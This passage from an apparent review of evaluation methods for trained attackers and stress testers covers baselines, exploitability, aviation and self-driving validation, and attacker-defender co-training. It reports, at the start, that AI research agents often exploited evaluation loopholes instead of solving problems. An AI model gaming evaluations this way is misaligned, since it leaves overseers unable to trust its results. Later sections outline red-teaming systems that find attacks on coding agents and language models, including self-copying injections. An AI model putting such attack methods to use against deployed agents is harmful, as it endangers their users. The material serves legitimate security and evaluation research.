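Manual review would probably rule out many attacks that first appear new. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions that AI agents had produced for problems in AI research, and only three (1.2%) still counted as novel after manual review. Most combined established techniques, and when agents did depart from standard methods, they more often exploited a loophole in the evaluation than found a novel solution. These agents were improving AI systems, not attacking them, so the percentage may not carry over to attacks, but the finding is a good reason to check a surprising attack for loopholes first.

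When an attack targets a real product, the product's maintainers can judge it. Security researchers can request a CVE, a public identifier for a vulnerability, and many papers use the number of CVEs as a sign of success. Schloegel and colleagues followed up 339 CVEs from 35 fuzzing papers. Maintainers had fixed or at least acknowledged 43% and ignored 20%. Another 11% were invalid, and the remaining 26% were still secret, so the researchers couldn't assess them. Three of the CVEs appeared in more than one paper, and in one case six CVEs referred to the same bug. A CVE isn't enough to show that an attack is new or real, but a maintainer's fix is decent evidence that it's real.

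### Giving cheaper searches the same budget

A trained attacker may find an attack that almost any search would have found. The simplest comparison is with random actions, and an agent that can't beat them hasn't learned anything useful. But random search hardly ever completes a long attack, so beating it on one shows little. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) criticises earlier studies of automated break-ins for comparing their agents only with random actions, and adds a hand-made decision tree as a second comparison. One of its learned agents needed fewer actions on average than the tree did.

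Exact search is a better comparison when the problem is small enough, as with Dijkstra's algorithm for fixed routes through a building, and it also shows how much the agent missed. The natural comparison for a trained language model is an untrained one, which accounted for part of the success of both GPT-Red and Trident's planner. In games, an attacker can also win through general skill, so Wang and colleagues checked that amateurs could beat their Go attacker.

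Random search can be hard to beat on short problems. Kang and colleagues gave random testing and five published fuzzing methods 12 hours each to make trained programs fail. Random testing came second of six on a simple car-control task and on a walking robot, and fourth on simulated city driving. It did well because it was fast. On the walking robot, it ran about 445,000 tests and found 8,026 distinct failures, while a method that spent time estimating the novelty of each test ran 87,000 and found 1,000. The winning method was also simple and fast, but nearly all of the driving failures it found were of the same two kinds, compared with about six kinds for random testing. Most of these methods don't use reinforcement learning, so the results show more generally that the time spent guiding a search can outweigh the benefit.

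When a learned fuzzer is compared with another fuzzer, its computing budget has to include training. *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing* (2018) gave early evidence that a learned fuzzer could beat a random one. In *FuzzerGym* (2018), a learned fuzzer and a conventional one each had 24 hours per run, but the learned one had already been trained. Of the 150 fuzzing papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed, eight divided computing resources unfairly, and in four of these the new tool got extra time to prepare.

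Extra preparation can be worthwhile if the agent works on many targets. Suppose training takes 240 hours, after which the agent finds an attack on each new target in one hour, and random search takes 25 hours per target. For n targets, the totals are

learned search: 240 + n hours

random search: 25n hours

The two use equal resources at ten targets, and learning uses fewer beyond that. FuzzerGym's agent trained on a single function and then helped to test quite different programs, so it could plausibly be reused on ten or more targets. The Sandia attacker can't be reused this way yet, because it needs new training for every building.

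### Eleven problems in 66 papers

A review by McFadden and colleagues shows how often researchers leave such questions open. The team narrowed 1,603 papers to 66, published from 2018 to 2025, that had appeared at leading venues or were often cited. These papers cover defence and detection as well as attack. The review leaves out systems in which several agents learn, so it provides little evidence about attackers and defenders that train together. Two reviewers checked each paper for eleven problems. They agreed on 81.5% of their initial ratings, settled the rest by discussion, and gave papers the benefit of the doubt.

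| Problem | Papers that clearly have it | Papers that partly have it |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration that training had settled | 28 | 19 |
| Missing details of the algorithm's settings | 21 | 24 |
| No analysis of variation between training runs | 38 | 6 |
| Hidden information treated as visible | 20 | 20 |
| Unclear states, actions, rewards or transitions | 4 | 35 |
| No allowance for opponents or systems that change | 23 | 13 |
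| Gains that may come from the environment's design | 15 | 18 |
| No full justification for using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 |
| Oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 |
| Security task modelled incorrectly | 17 | 6 |
| Assumptions that don't hold in practice | 10 | 9 |

Every paper had at least two of these problems. The average was 5.8 per paper counting partial cases, and about three counting only clear cases.

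The most common problem was that papers did not fully demonstrate convergence (47 papers, 71.2%). In addition, 44 papers (66.7%) did not properly analyse how much results varied between training runs. These omissions matter most when a paper reports that an agent found no attacks, or that one method found more than another, because a single lucky or unfinished run could produce either result.

Half of the papers didn't fully show that their gains came from the learned policy. In six of the 15 clear cases, the paper acknowledged this but didn't try to separate the sources of improvement. An agent may do well because its designers gave it powerful actions or extra information, in which case a simpler method with the same advantages might do just as well.

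McFadden and colleagues demonstrated this with agents that alter the record of a malicious program's behaviour until a detector classifies it as harmless. They compared agents that could see the detector's internal state, agents that couldn't, and a policy that chose its changes at random, with 20 runs of each. The trained agents could do better than the random policy, but the random policy was already strong, so the available actions accounted for much of the success. Access to the detector's internal state didn't reliably help. The random policy's success should worry a designer more than the trained agents' success, because it shows that an attacker wouldn't need to learn much to fool this detector.

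Another experiment changed only what the agent could observe. The agent looked for places where an attacker could make a website run code in a visitor's browser. In the original environment, several different test inputs looked identical to the agent. McFadden and colleagues gave each its own description, which increased the observation from 47 numbers to 53. The agent then found 85.3% of the known vulnerabilities, up from 75.2%.

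McFadden and colleagues call the improvement significant, but their evidence is weaker than that. Over 20 runs, the 95% confidence intervals were 59.4% to 90.9% for the original environment and 76.7% to 94.0% for the new one. The combined margin of error is √(15.8² + 8.7²), or about 18 points, which is larger than the 10-point difference. The change probably helped, but the difference could be due to chance. If the change did help, a paper that introduced the clearer observations and a new learning algorithm together might have credited the algorithm.

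### Coding agents as rival searchers

By 2026, researchers could also have a coding agent look for weaknesses without training it on the target. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes why a target might fail and what evidence would disprove that explanation. A second agent then designs an attack to test the explanation, and a third compares the target's behaviour with the prediction. Fixing the explanation in advance keeps the agents from inventing a reason for a success afterwards.

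The system keeps an explanation only if tests have confirmed it at least three times, at least one confirmed attack has succeeded, and

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

An attack confirmed in three of three tests scores 4/5 = 0.8 and passes, but one confirmed in three of six scores 4/8 = 0.5 and fails. Scoring this way keeps a single lucky success from counting as a discovery.

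Mao and colleagues tested the system on the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, each running three different Chinese models instead of its maker's own. The system collected 117 explanations, which fell into eight families. With one attempt at each new case, attacks based on these explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five rival methods. Removing the agent that criticises the others' work lowered success during the search only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered success on new cases by almost 18 points. Success during the search is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone has understood the weakness. Fixing the conditions that the explanations identified cut the attack success rate by 41 points on one benchmark.

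However, the comparison was uneven. The system searched with Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the other methods used Qwen-3.7-Max, so some of its lead may come from better models. It also made fewer attempts than the other methods, but it may not have used less compute, because each attempt involved several agents.

None of the five rivals was an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, so the study can't show whether such training is necessary. OpenAI's results are mixed. GPT-Red solved harder data-theft tasks than GPT-5.5 did, but GPT-5.5, running as a coding agent, found one of the self-copying injections.

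Coding agents also start with a lot of human knowledge. In *Claudini* (2026), they produced methods for attacking language models that beat more than 30 existing ones at a fixed computing budget, but they did much worse without a library of earlier methods. The case for reinforcement learning is therefore strongest where people have written little about the target, as with the undocumented caches in Intel's processors, or where the weakness is hard to work out from a description, as with the rings in Go. A fair test would give a coding agent the same access to KataGo and as much computing as the Go attacker used. It would also need a rule on whether the agent may train its own attacker, since a capable agent might choose that as the best way to win.

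## What does a score against a trained attacker measure?

Even when an attack is real, its success rate measures only how well one attacker does against one defence. Designers usually want to know how well the best possible attacker would do, or how often the system will fail in ordinary use. A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other.

### The worst case

Game theorists measure the worst case with *exploitability*. For a defence d,

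exploitability(d) = maxₐ u(a, d) − v*

Here u(a, d) is the average gain of attacker a against d, and "max" selects the attacker that gains most, called the *best response* to d. The *value of the game*, v*, is the attacker's gain when both sides play optimally.

Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors each night, and an intruder tries one of them. A guard who chooses at random stops half of all intruders, whichever door they try, and no guard can guarantee more, so the value of the game is 0.5. A guard who watches the left door on 80% of nights lets in 80% of intruders who go right, so this guard's exploitability is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. But if the only test is an intruder who always goes left, this guard fails 20% of the time and looks better than the random guard, who fails 50% of the time.

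Exploitability measures how far a defence falls short of the best use of the same resources. The random guard has an exploitability of zero, even though intruders still get in half the time. A designer choosing between two buildings therefore needs the best attacker's success rate rather than the exploitability.

As with the Go programs, a trained attacker's result is a *lower bound* on the worst case, because the best possible attacker would do at least as well. If the trained attacker gets in 30% of the time, the worst-case success rate is at least 30%, give or take sampling error. If it never gets in, the lower bound is zero, which is true of any system.

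An upper bound has to come from another method. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that formal verification can prove that a mathematical model of a system contains no failures. But it scales poorly to large systems, so engineers often simplify the model first, and the proof covers only the simplified version.

Exploitability also leaves out how hard an attack is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training the attacker needed, which is useful in security because attackers have limited budgets. For example, the attacker that beat KataGo after the ban on early passing needed about 100 times as much training as the first attacker.

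### Stronger attackers, and what they found in poker

Finding a stronger attacker tightens the lower bound. The thesis *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that once the defence is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so any algorithm for such problems can search for the best response. Timbers and colleagues call a best response found by learning an *approximate best response*. In Leduc poker, their program took 150 seconds to do what an exact calculation does in 30 millionths of a second, so learning makes sense only where the exact calculation is infeasible.

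Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a simpler attacker for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Their *local best response* doesn't learn. It can query the program under test for the probability of each action with each possible hand. It uses these probabilities and the program's actual choices to work out how likely each of the 1,326 hands is. It then takes the action with the best expected result, assuming nobody will bet again.

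In the 2016 computer poker competition, the top three programs were separated by less than 0.024 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand in their matches against each other. Lisý and Bowling tested two of these programs and two older ones, and their attacker won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from each. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 per hand, so all four programs would have done better against a worst-case opponent by always folding.

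Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but it lost more to the attacker, up to 4,020 per hand compared with up to 3,302 for Act1. *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a later poker program, reports no discernible relationship between exploitability and head-to-head results in limit hold'em, a smaller game where exploitability can be calculated.

Local best response could also greatly underestimate a program's weaknesses. Against one older program, it won 619 per hand when it could bet from the start and 5,062 when it had to wait until the third round. The restriction helped because local best response was greedy and otherwise bet too early. Against another program, it lost 536 per hand when restricted to a few bet sizes, although an exact best response with the same restriction would have won 90. It won 2,403 against that program when it could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds,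 so the first test alone would have made the program look safe.

It therefore helps to try several attackers and keep the highest score, since a bad attacker's result can't invalidate the bound set by a good one. The best attacker should then be run on a fresh set of trials, because the highest of many scores is probably due partly to luck.

Recent work tries to learn more from each trial. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) adapt the Dreamer algorithm to two-player games with hidden information. In five test games, the adapted algorithm needed substantially fewer real games early in training than the same methods without a world model. They warn that a world model given only one player's actions can't distinguish the rules of the environment from the opponent's habits. This shouldn't matter much for an attacker facing one fixed defence, but its model will be partly wrong as soon as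 the defence changes.

A best response may be a poor player in general. *StratFormer* (2026) notes that a best response can be highly exploitable if its model of the opponent is wrong, and amateurs could beat the KataGo attacker. A player that is very hard to exploit may also be a weak attacker, so a good all-round opponent is a poor test of the worst case. When Timbers and colleagues set a nearly optimal Leduc poker player against a badly flawed one, the nearly optimal player won only 30% of what a best response could have won.

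### How a ranking can reverse

The figures in this example are invented. A designer tests two buildings against the same fixed attacker, then trains a new attacker on each building with the same budget.

| Attacker | Success against design A | Success against design B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 20% | 5% |
| Retrained on each design | 35% | 60% |

Against the fixed attacker, B looks four times as safe as A. Perhaps B blocks the routes this attacker uses but opens another that it never tries. An attacker retrained against B would find that route, and B would then look much worse. Something similar happened to the network defenders that did well against a script. They did worse once Trident's planner trained against them, though this changed the size of their losses more than how they ranked.

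The second row shows only that the worst case is at least 35% for A and at least 60% for B. A's could be 90%, so the row still doesn't prove that A is the better design. The case for A is stronger if its attackers stopped improving long before training ended and several separate runs reached about the same level. The designer can also run B's attacker on A, since an attack learned on another system sometimes works better than one learned on the target itself. If the attacker retrained on A had reached only 15%, the lower bound for A would have stayed at 20%, because the fixed attacker had already reached that.

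### No success in 300 trials

An attacker with a true success rate of 1% would fail 300 independent trials in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. After 300 failures, the designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that this attacker's success rate is below about 1%. After n failures, the 95% upper limit is approximately 3/n. The trials must be independent, so replaying one simulated attack 300 times from the same random seed counts as a single trial.

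The limit doesn't apply to a different attacker. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, for example, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in front of it. Random errors in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts the collision rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. They then trained an agent to choose the errors, and the truck collided in 94.6% of 300 runs. Both figures can be right because they are collision rates under different sources of error.

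Addressing this takes more training runs rather than more trials with the same attacker, and the same calculation applies to those runs. If ten independent runs all fail to produce a working attacker, the chance that another run would produce one is below about 26%, with 95% confidence. That is weak assurance for ten training runs, and it covers only runs with the same algorithm and budget.

### Searching for likely failures

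Many failures matter only if they are reasonably likely. Another car can always swerve into a self-driving car at the last moment, and no software can prevent the crash. *Adaptive stress testing*, the method that Warner and colleagues used, therefore trains an agent to cause a failure through the most probable sequence of events it can find. In the version that Lee and colleagues describe, the reward is

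during the attempt: log p(x) at each step

at the end: R if the system fails, −d if it doesn't

Here x is the disturbance the agent chooses, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn, and p(x) is its probability (strictly, its probability density). R is a fixed bonus, and d measures how far the system was from failing, which gives the agent something to learn from before its first success. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Two events with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.01 and add −4.6 to the reward. One event with a probability of 0.5 and another with a probability of 0.001 have a joint probability of 0.0005 and add −7.6. If both sequences lead to a failure, the agent receives a higher reward for the first.

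Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace the older TCAS. The agent controlled what the pilots did, apart from the climbs and descents that ACAS X ordered. The agent used a form of tree search instead of a neural network. A failure meant two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

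The agent found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. In the two-aircraft tests, random simulation found none in the same computing time. These figures aren't the failure rate of ACAS X, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and the agent then made things worse. Lee and colleagues say that when the search found no failure, they couldn't tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed one.

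Some failures occurred because pilots in the simulation took five seconds to respond to a first instruction. If the aircraft crossed in altitude during that delay, a pilot could end up climbing towards the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they got closer without separating vertically. This problem arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs, and the developers already knew about it and were working on it.

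The researchers also searched 2,700 encounters for cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't. They found 28, from ten starting situations. The opposite search found 39, from 22. ACAS X was safer overall, with 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions in large random simulations, but the first search shows designers where it does worse than TCAS.

In the 2026 truck experiment, the stress-testing agent's failures were much less probable than those from a second method, which trained a diffusion model to generate position errors. The diffusion model caused collisions in only 3.1% of runs, but its errors were about as likely as those in ordinary random runs. The researchers attributed five of its nine collisions to the planner and judged the other four physically unavoidable. The agent also suffered from mode collapse, meaning that it kept producing similar failures. Neither the agent's 94.6% nor the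 diffusion model's 3.1% estimates how often the truck would crash. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) proposes measuring separately how often a method produces failures, how typical they are, and how much of the full range they cover.

### From staged crashes to an accident rate

Adversarial tests can estimate an ordinary accident rate if each crash counts in proportion to how likely it would be in real life. This is *importance weighting*:

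accident rate ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ · P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

In test i, xᵢ is everything the other drivers did, and cᵢ is 1 if there was a crash and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that behaviour in real traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one real trip in 10,000, and the test makes it happen on half of all trips. Each test trip with a cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If 1,000 test trips include 500 cut-ins and 100 of these end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002, or one crash per 50,000 trips. It would take about five million ordinary trips to see 100 such crashes.

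Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated traffic to do this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. Most cars drove normally, but at critical moments the agent set the chance that one selected car would make a dangerous move. The agent was rewarded for estimates that varied less, not simply for more crashes. Because danger is rare, the researchers trained only on the critical moments. In a related experiment, this meant discarding 99.3% of the steps, and an agent trained on every step learned nothing useful.

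In a basic motorway test, the self-driving car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic as in normal traffic. After weighting, the crash rates estimated from the two kinds of traffic agreed within the precision of the test. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 test drives in the trained traffic, compared with 190 million in normal traffic. The researchers also drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks, where 156 and 117 tests were enough.

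The formula works only if every behaviour that could cause a crash in real traffic has some chance of occurring in the test. If mode collapse made the trained traffic stop making one kind of dangerous move altogether, the estimate would leave out all the crashes that move causes, and the car would look safer than it is. Weighted results also need their own confidence limits, because a few tests with large weights can dominate the total. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes limits that hold for a finite number of samples.

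The same group has since turned the method into a proposed safety test for outside assessors. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each simulated driver a chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle, and adjust such errors until the mix of crashes resembles real records. In *Part II* (2026), the simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The match is close partly because of the adjustment.

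Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 330 miles in this test, or roughly 1,000 times as often as people do. The gap is so large that even a sizeable error in the simulated traffic wouldn't change the conclusion that the system crashes more often than people. The system also stopped unexpectedly in some roundabouts during the test, a problem its developers then fixed.

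### Why the weights fail for deliberate attackers

Importance weighting needs P, the real-world probability of each event, which can be hard to get even for accidents. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) says that this distribution is rarely available for realistic tests of autonomous systems. Researchers can at least learn from past accidents. In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2025), by Lu, Wang and colleagues, simulated road users learn risky behaviour from human crashes. Warner and colleagues avoided measuring the truck's sensor errors by assuming the largest errors a safety specification would allow.

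A deliberate attacker chooses actions for the harm they do. In the cut-in example, the accident rate was one trip in 50,000 because careless drivers seldom cut in so dangerously. A malicious driver could do it on every trip and cause a crash on one in five. The weight of 0.0002 therefore no longer applies, even though the test and the crashes are the same.

Records of past attacks don't solve the problem, because attackers respond to the defence. If a designer makes the car better at handling cut-ins, careless drivers will drive as before, but malicious ones will try something else. An attack nobody has used may become the most common one within days of its publication. A threat model specifies what an attacker can do, but doesn't estimate how often anyone will do it.

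To estimate the number of break-ins per year, a system's owner has to assume how many attackers there will be and which attacks they will choose. The trained attacker can be used to estimate the chance of success for each attack it has learned. The owner should state the assumptions next to the result so that readers can see how much it depends on them.

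## How are trained attackers used to compare and harden designs?

A designer can choose between two systems by finding out which one a capable attacker would do worse against. The designer doesn't need to predict how many attackers there will be, because both systems would face much the same people. Trained attackers suit this comparison, provided they have an equal chance to learn each design's weaknesses.

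### A test procedure

Researchers have mostly used the following safeguards one or two at a time. Together they make a reasonable test.

1. Write down the threat model and the essential functions that the system must keep performing, such as taking orders or showing patients' records. Both stay the same for every design.
2. Train a new attacker on each design, with the same algorithm and the same amount of computing. Check that this pays for a similar number of attempts, because a design that is slow to simulate would otherwise face a less practised attacker.
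3. Repeat the training several times from different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine an agent's random choices.
4. Add other kinds of attacker, such as scripts, exact search, human specialists, and attackers that trained on the rival designs.
5. Keep some attackers hidden from the designers, who see only the scores.
6. Report the worst result and the typical result for each design, along with the harm to essential functions and to ordinary users.
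7. Change the design and train new attackers against it. Run the old attackers again as well, in case the change has reopened an old hole.

The table shows why step 6 asks for two results. The figures are invented, and each run is a separately trained attacker.

| Design | Success rates in five runs | Typical (median) | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12%, 15%, 14%, 13%, 48% | 14% | 48% |
| B | 25%, 27%, 24%, 28%, 26% | 26% | 28% |

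Design A looks safer on a typical run, but one of the five attackers found a weakness in it that the other four missed. A real attacker can train five times and use the best result, so B is the safer choice until someone fixes the weakness. If the fix works, A may be the better design.

A hidden attacker loses its value once designers have studied how it wins and fixed the problem. By then it is a known attack, and the next round needs a new hidden one.

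The whole procedure takes a lot of computation because every design needs several training runs in every round. Designers can avoid some of this computation by testing each change against old attackers first and dropping any that does badly. A change that does well still needs a new attacker, because the old ones can't reveal what new weaknesses it has introduced.

### Frozen and retrained attackers

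A *frozen* attacker is one that gets no further training. If it succeeds in 40% of attempts against this year's design and 3% against next year's, the difference must come from the system or from chance, because the attacker hasn't changed. It also takes so little compute that designers can run it after every small edit.

A defence can become good at stopping one particular attacker and little else. *MACTA* reports that one version of Cyclone, a detector of cache attacks, caught 99.5% of attempts at the textbook attack it had trained on, but at most 0.1% of those by attackers that had learned through reinforcement learning. For the same reason, OpenAI trains attackers instead of relying on collections of known attacks. Its latest models have also "saturated" the commonly used tests, scoring too close to perfect for the tests to show further progress.

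A retrained attacker has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It looks for whatever is weak in the current design, so designers can't prepare for a known pattern of attack. But its success also depends on the training algorithm, the budget and luck. For example, KataGo's results got worse between December 2023 and May 2024, probably because researchers had trained a better attacker.

It helps to test a redesign against both the old attacker and a new one trained in the same way on the new design. Suppose the old attacker's success rate falls from 40% to 3% after the redesign, and the new attacker succeeds 35% of the time. The redesign mostly stopped the known attack, but it reduced the success rate of an attacker that adapts only slightly, from 40% to 35%, which could easily be luck if there were few training runs.

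When a better training algorithm appears, the tester should use it to train attackers against the old design as well as the new one. Suppose last year's attacker succeeded against the old design 40% of the time. Attackers trained with the better algorithm succeed 55% of the time against the old design and 50% against the new one. The new design is slightly better, although comparing its 50% with last year's 40% would suggest it is worse.

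### Measuring more than attack success

An attack success rate doesn't distinguish a five-minute interruption from a week-long one. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) suggests three measures that do. T is the time from the first successful attack to recovery, M is the largest drop in performance, and D is the performance gap that remains after recovery.

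Suppose an online shop normally handles 100 orders a minute, and its performance stays at its lowest level until recovery. These figures are also invented.

| Measure | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recovery (T) | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
| Largest drop (M) | 80 orders a minute | 30 orders a minute |
| Remaining gap (D) | 0 | 5 orders a minute |
| Orders lost in 8 hours | 2,400 | 8,400 |

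Design A has the deeper drop but loses far fewer orders, so the shop would prefer it. A hospital might prefer B if it couldn't cope with losing 80% of its computer services for even half an hour. This is why the procedure has to start with the essential functions.

#### One measure at work

Cadet and colleagues count how often an attacker disrupts each critical server and weight each disruption by the harm it does to the defender's goals. To compare networks and attacks, they divide this loss by the largest loss possible in the same period:

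normalised loss = ΔR / ΔRₘₐₓ

The maximum, ΔRₘₐₓ, is the loss if, at every step, the attacker disrupted the server whose disruption does the most damage. A result of 0 means no disruption, and 1 means the worst possible disruption.

Their simulated company has three critical servers, which handle logins, the database and the website. An attack on the website can make services unavailable or change what the site displays, but it doesn't reveal secret data. Suppose the attacker disrupts the website in 30 of 100 steps, and each disruption has a cost of 1 for each of the two goals it affects. If secrecy, availability and correct records each have a weight of 1/3, then

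normalised loss = 30 × (1/3 + 1/3) / 100 = 0.20

If availability has a weight of 0.8 and the other goals have 0.1 each, then

normalised loss = 30 × (0.8 + 0.1) / 100 = 0.27

The attack is the same in both cases, so the owner has to choose the weights before seeing the results. Otherwise, the owner could easily choose weights that favour a preferred design.

Cadet and colleagues compared five defences. The table gives the average number of disruptions over 100 games.

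| Defence | Disruptions |
|---|---|
| Watches without acting | 964 |
| Restores suspicious machines by a fixed rule | 837 |
| Trained with PPO | 99 |
| Trained with PPO, and must respond at once to signs of intrusion | 29 |
| The same, and sets up decoys in advance | 2 |

Plotting the loss over time shows whether a defence recovers, which these totals leave out. In the game the researchers examined most closely, the ordinary PPO defence suffered badly at first but then recovered, while the fixed rule never restored the disrupted service. Averages can also hide the worst attacks. The researchers sorted 100 attacks on the PPO defence into three groups by the shape of the loss. One group, with 16% of the attacks, peaked at about 0.4, compared with about 0.2 for the overall average. A designer would do well to start with that group.

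These tests used the scripted B-Line attacker, so the results show how the defences perform against one fixed opponent. The decoys might work less well against an attacker that learns to recognise them, as Trident's planner did in CyberWheel.

#### The cost to ordinary users

The formula also leaves out harm the defender does. Restoring a server interrupts the people using it, but only the attacker's disruptions count towards the loss. In Nyberg and colleagues' tests, this kind of harm helped make some defences worse than doing nothing.

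A tester should therefore also run each design with ordinary users and no attacker, and record how many requests it rejects and how often it raises a false alarm. These problems affect owners every day, whereas an attack may never happen.

### Training both sides together

If the defence is also a learning program, training can replace some of the redesign. The attacker and defender take turns learning, and each improvement gives the other side something new to overcome. But they can also cycle through the same strategies without improving overall.

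Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example of *cycling*. If the attacker plays rock, the defender learns to play paper. The attacker then switches to scissors, the defender to rock, the attacker to paper and the defender to scissors, which brings the attacker back to rock. Each side learned to beat its current opponent every time it trained, but neither has improved. Cycling involves *forgetting*, because a defender that has moved from paper to scissors now loses to the rock it used to beat. The best strategy is to choose among all three at random, but training against only the latest opponent doesn't push a learner toward it.

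#### Keeping old opponents

*Fictitious play*, an idea from 1951, has each side learn the best response to a mixture of all the opponent's past strategies. Suppose the opponent has played rock twice and then paper once. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the average scores against this mixture are

rock: −1/3

paper: +2/3

scissors: −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3

Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors has faced three opponents, who played rock, rock and then paper. A learner that responds to all three chooses paper. One that responded only to the last opponent would choose scissors, which loses to the two that played rock. As the first learner keeps playing, each choice approaches one third of its total plays. Its latest choice is still easy to beat, so a defender should use the mixture of its past strategies rather than only the last one.

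*Double oracle*, from 2003, gives more weight to the past strategies that matter most. Each side starts with a short list of strategies. The method finds each side's best mixture of the strategies on these lists, then adds to each list the best response to the opponent's mixture. It repeats this until neither side can gain from an addition. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with only rock, each adds paper. Paper is then the best choice on the list, so each adds scissors. With all three available, the best mixture is one third of each, and the method stops because no addition helps.

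A network or a cache allows too many strategies to calculate a best response exactly. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), from 2017, uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate one. It also has to estimate how well every attacker on the list does against every defender. With 20 on each side, there are 400 pairings, and each needs many games if chance affects the outcome. *MACTA* uses fictitious play for this reason.

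#### Learning when to act in a network

In *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, Hammar and Stadler (2020) trained an attacker and a defender together, both starting from random strategies. The simulated network had only four machines, including the attacker's own. The attacker could scan a machine or attack it in one of four ways, and the defender could strengthen a machine or improve its monitoring. To reduce cycling between strategies, they sometimes trained each agent against earlier versions of its opponent.

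In two scenarios with strong initial defences, the strategies stabilised after about 1,000 rounds of training. In a third, with weak defences, they oscillated more and more widely, so training against a pool of old opponents doesn't guarantee stability. The agents had learned predictable strategies against fixed opponents, but the strategies that stabilised against learning opponents were partly random, as in rock-paper-scissors. Hammar and Stadler tested the agents against two simple scripts and against each other, but didn't train a new attacker against the finished defender.

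For their next experiment, in *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2022) reduced the contest to decisions about timing. The attacker decides when to begin an intrusion and when to stop. The defender sees only security alerts and decides when to take each of seven measures, from cancelling users' certificates to blocking all outside access. The reward accounts for both the disruption to ordinary users if the defender acts too early and the damage the intruder does if the defender acts too late.

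The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, the defender's best response is to act once the probability of an intrusion passes a threshold. Their version of fictitious play therefore only has to learn a few thresholds, and it converged much faster than a general method that uses neural networks.

Exploitability, measured as the sum of what each side could gain by switching to a nearly exact best response, fell to a small value during training. Two fixed defences, one of which acted on every alert, did worse as the attacker learned, while the trained defender improved. The results were almost the same on an emulated network with 31 components and real attack tools.

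This is stronger evidence than a win over a training partner, because finding a best response means searching for any remaining weakness. But it covers only weaknesses in timing, since the attacker picked its commands at random from a list of 25 once an intrusion had begun. Hammar and Stadler call the model simplistic.

#### Cache attackers and detectors

*MACTA* applies fictitious play to the cache-guessing game from AutoCAT. A detector watches how programs use a small simulated cache and stops them if it suspects an attack. The attacker trains first, and the method saves five versions of it during training. The detector then trains against all five, the attacker trains against the saved detectors, and the cycle repeats. For comparison, the researchers trained other attackers and detectors by simple alternation, in which each side faces only its latest opponent.

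The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm. Except for Cyclone and the textbook attack, the detectors had not trained against the attackers they faced.

| Detector | Textbook attack | AutoCAT attacker | Alternation attacker | Fictitious-play attacker | Ordinary programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone, trained on the textbook attack | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Simple alternation | 0.9% | 7.3% | 6.4% | 8.4% | 0.4% |
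| Fictitious play | 97.8% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 31.2% | 1.1% |

The alternation detector caught its own training partner 98.3% of the time, but only 6.4% of attackers produced by the same method in other runs. Testing it only against its partner would have made it look excellent. Fictitious play produced a much better detector, as well as an attacker that was harder to catch because it had learned to behave more like an ordinary program.

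The researchers then froze the fictitious-play detector and trained new attackers against it from scratch. These attackers took longer to learn, but eventually made about four correct guesses per game, compared with about five when there was no detector. The detector had caught nearly all attacks of three unfamiliar kinds, but it reduced the correct guesses of attackers that could adapt to it by only about 20%. Steps 2 and 7 of the procedure would reveal this kind of gap.

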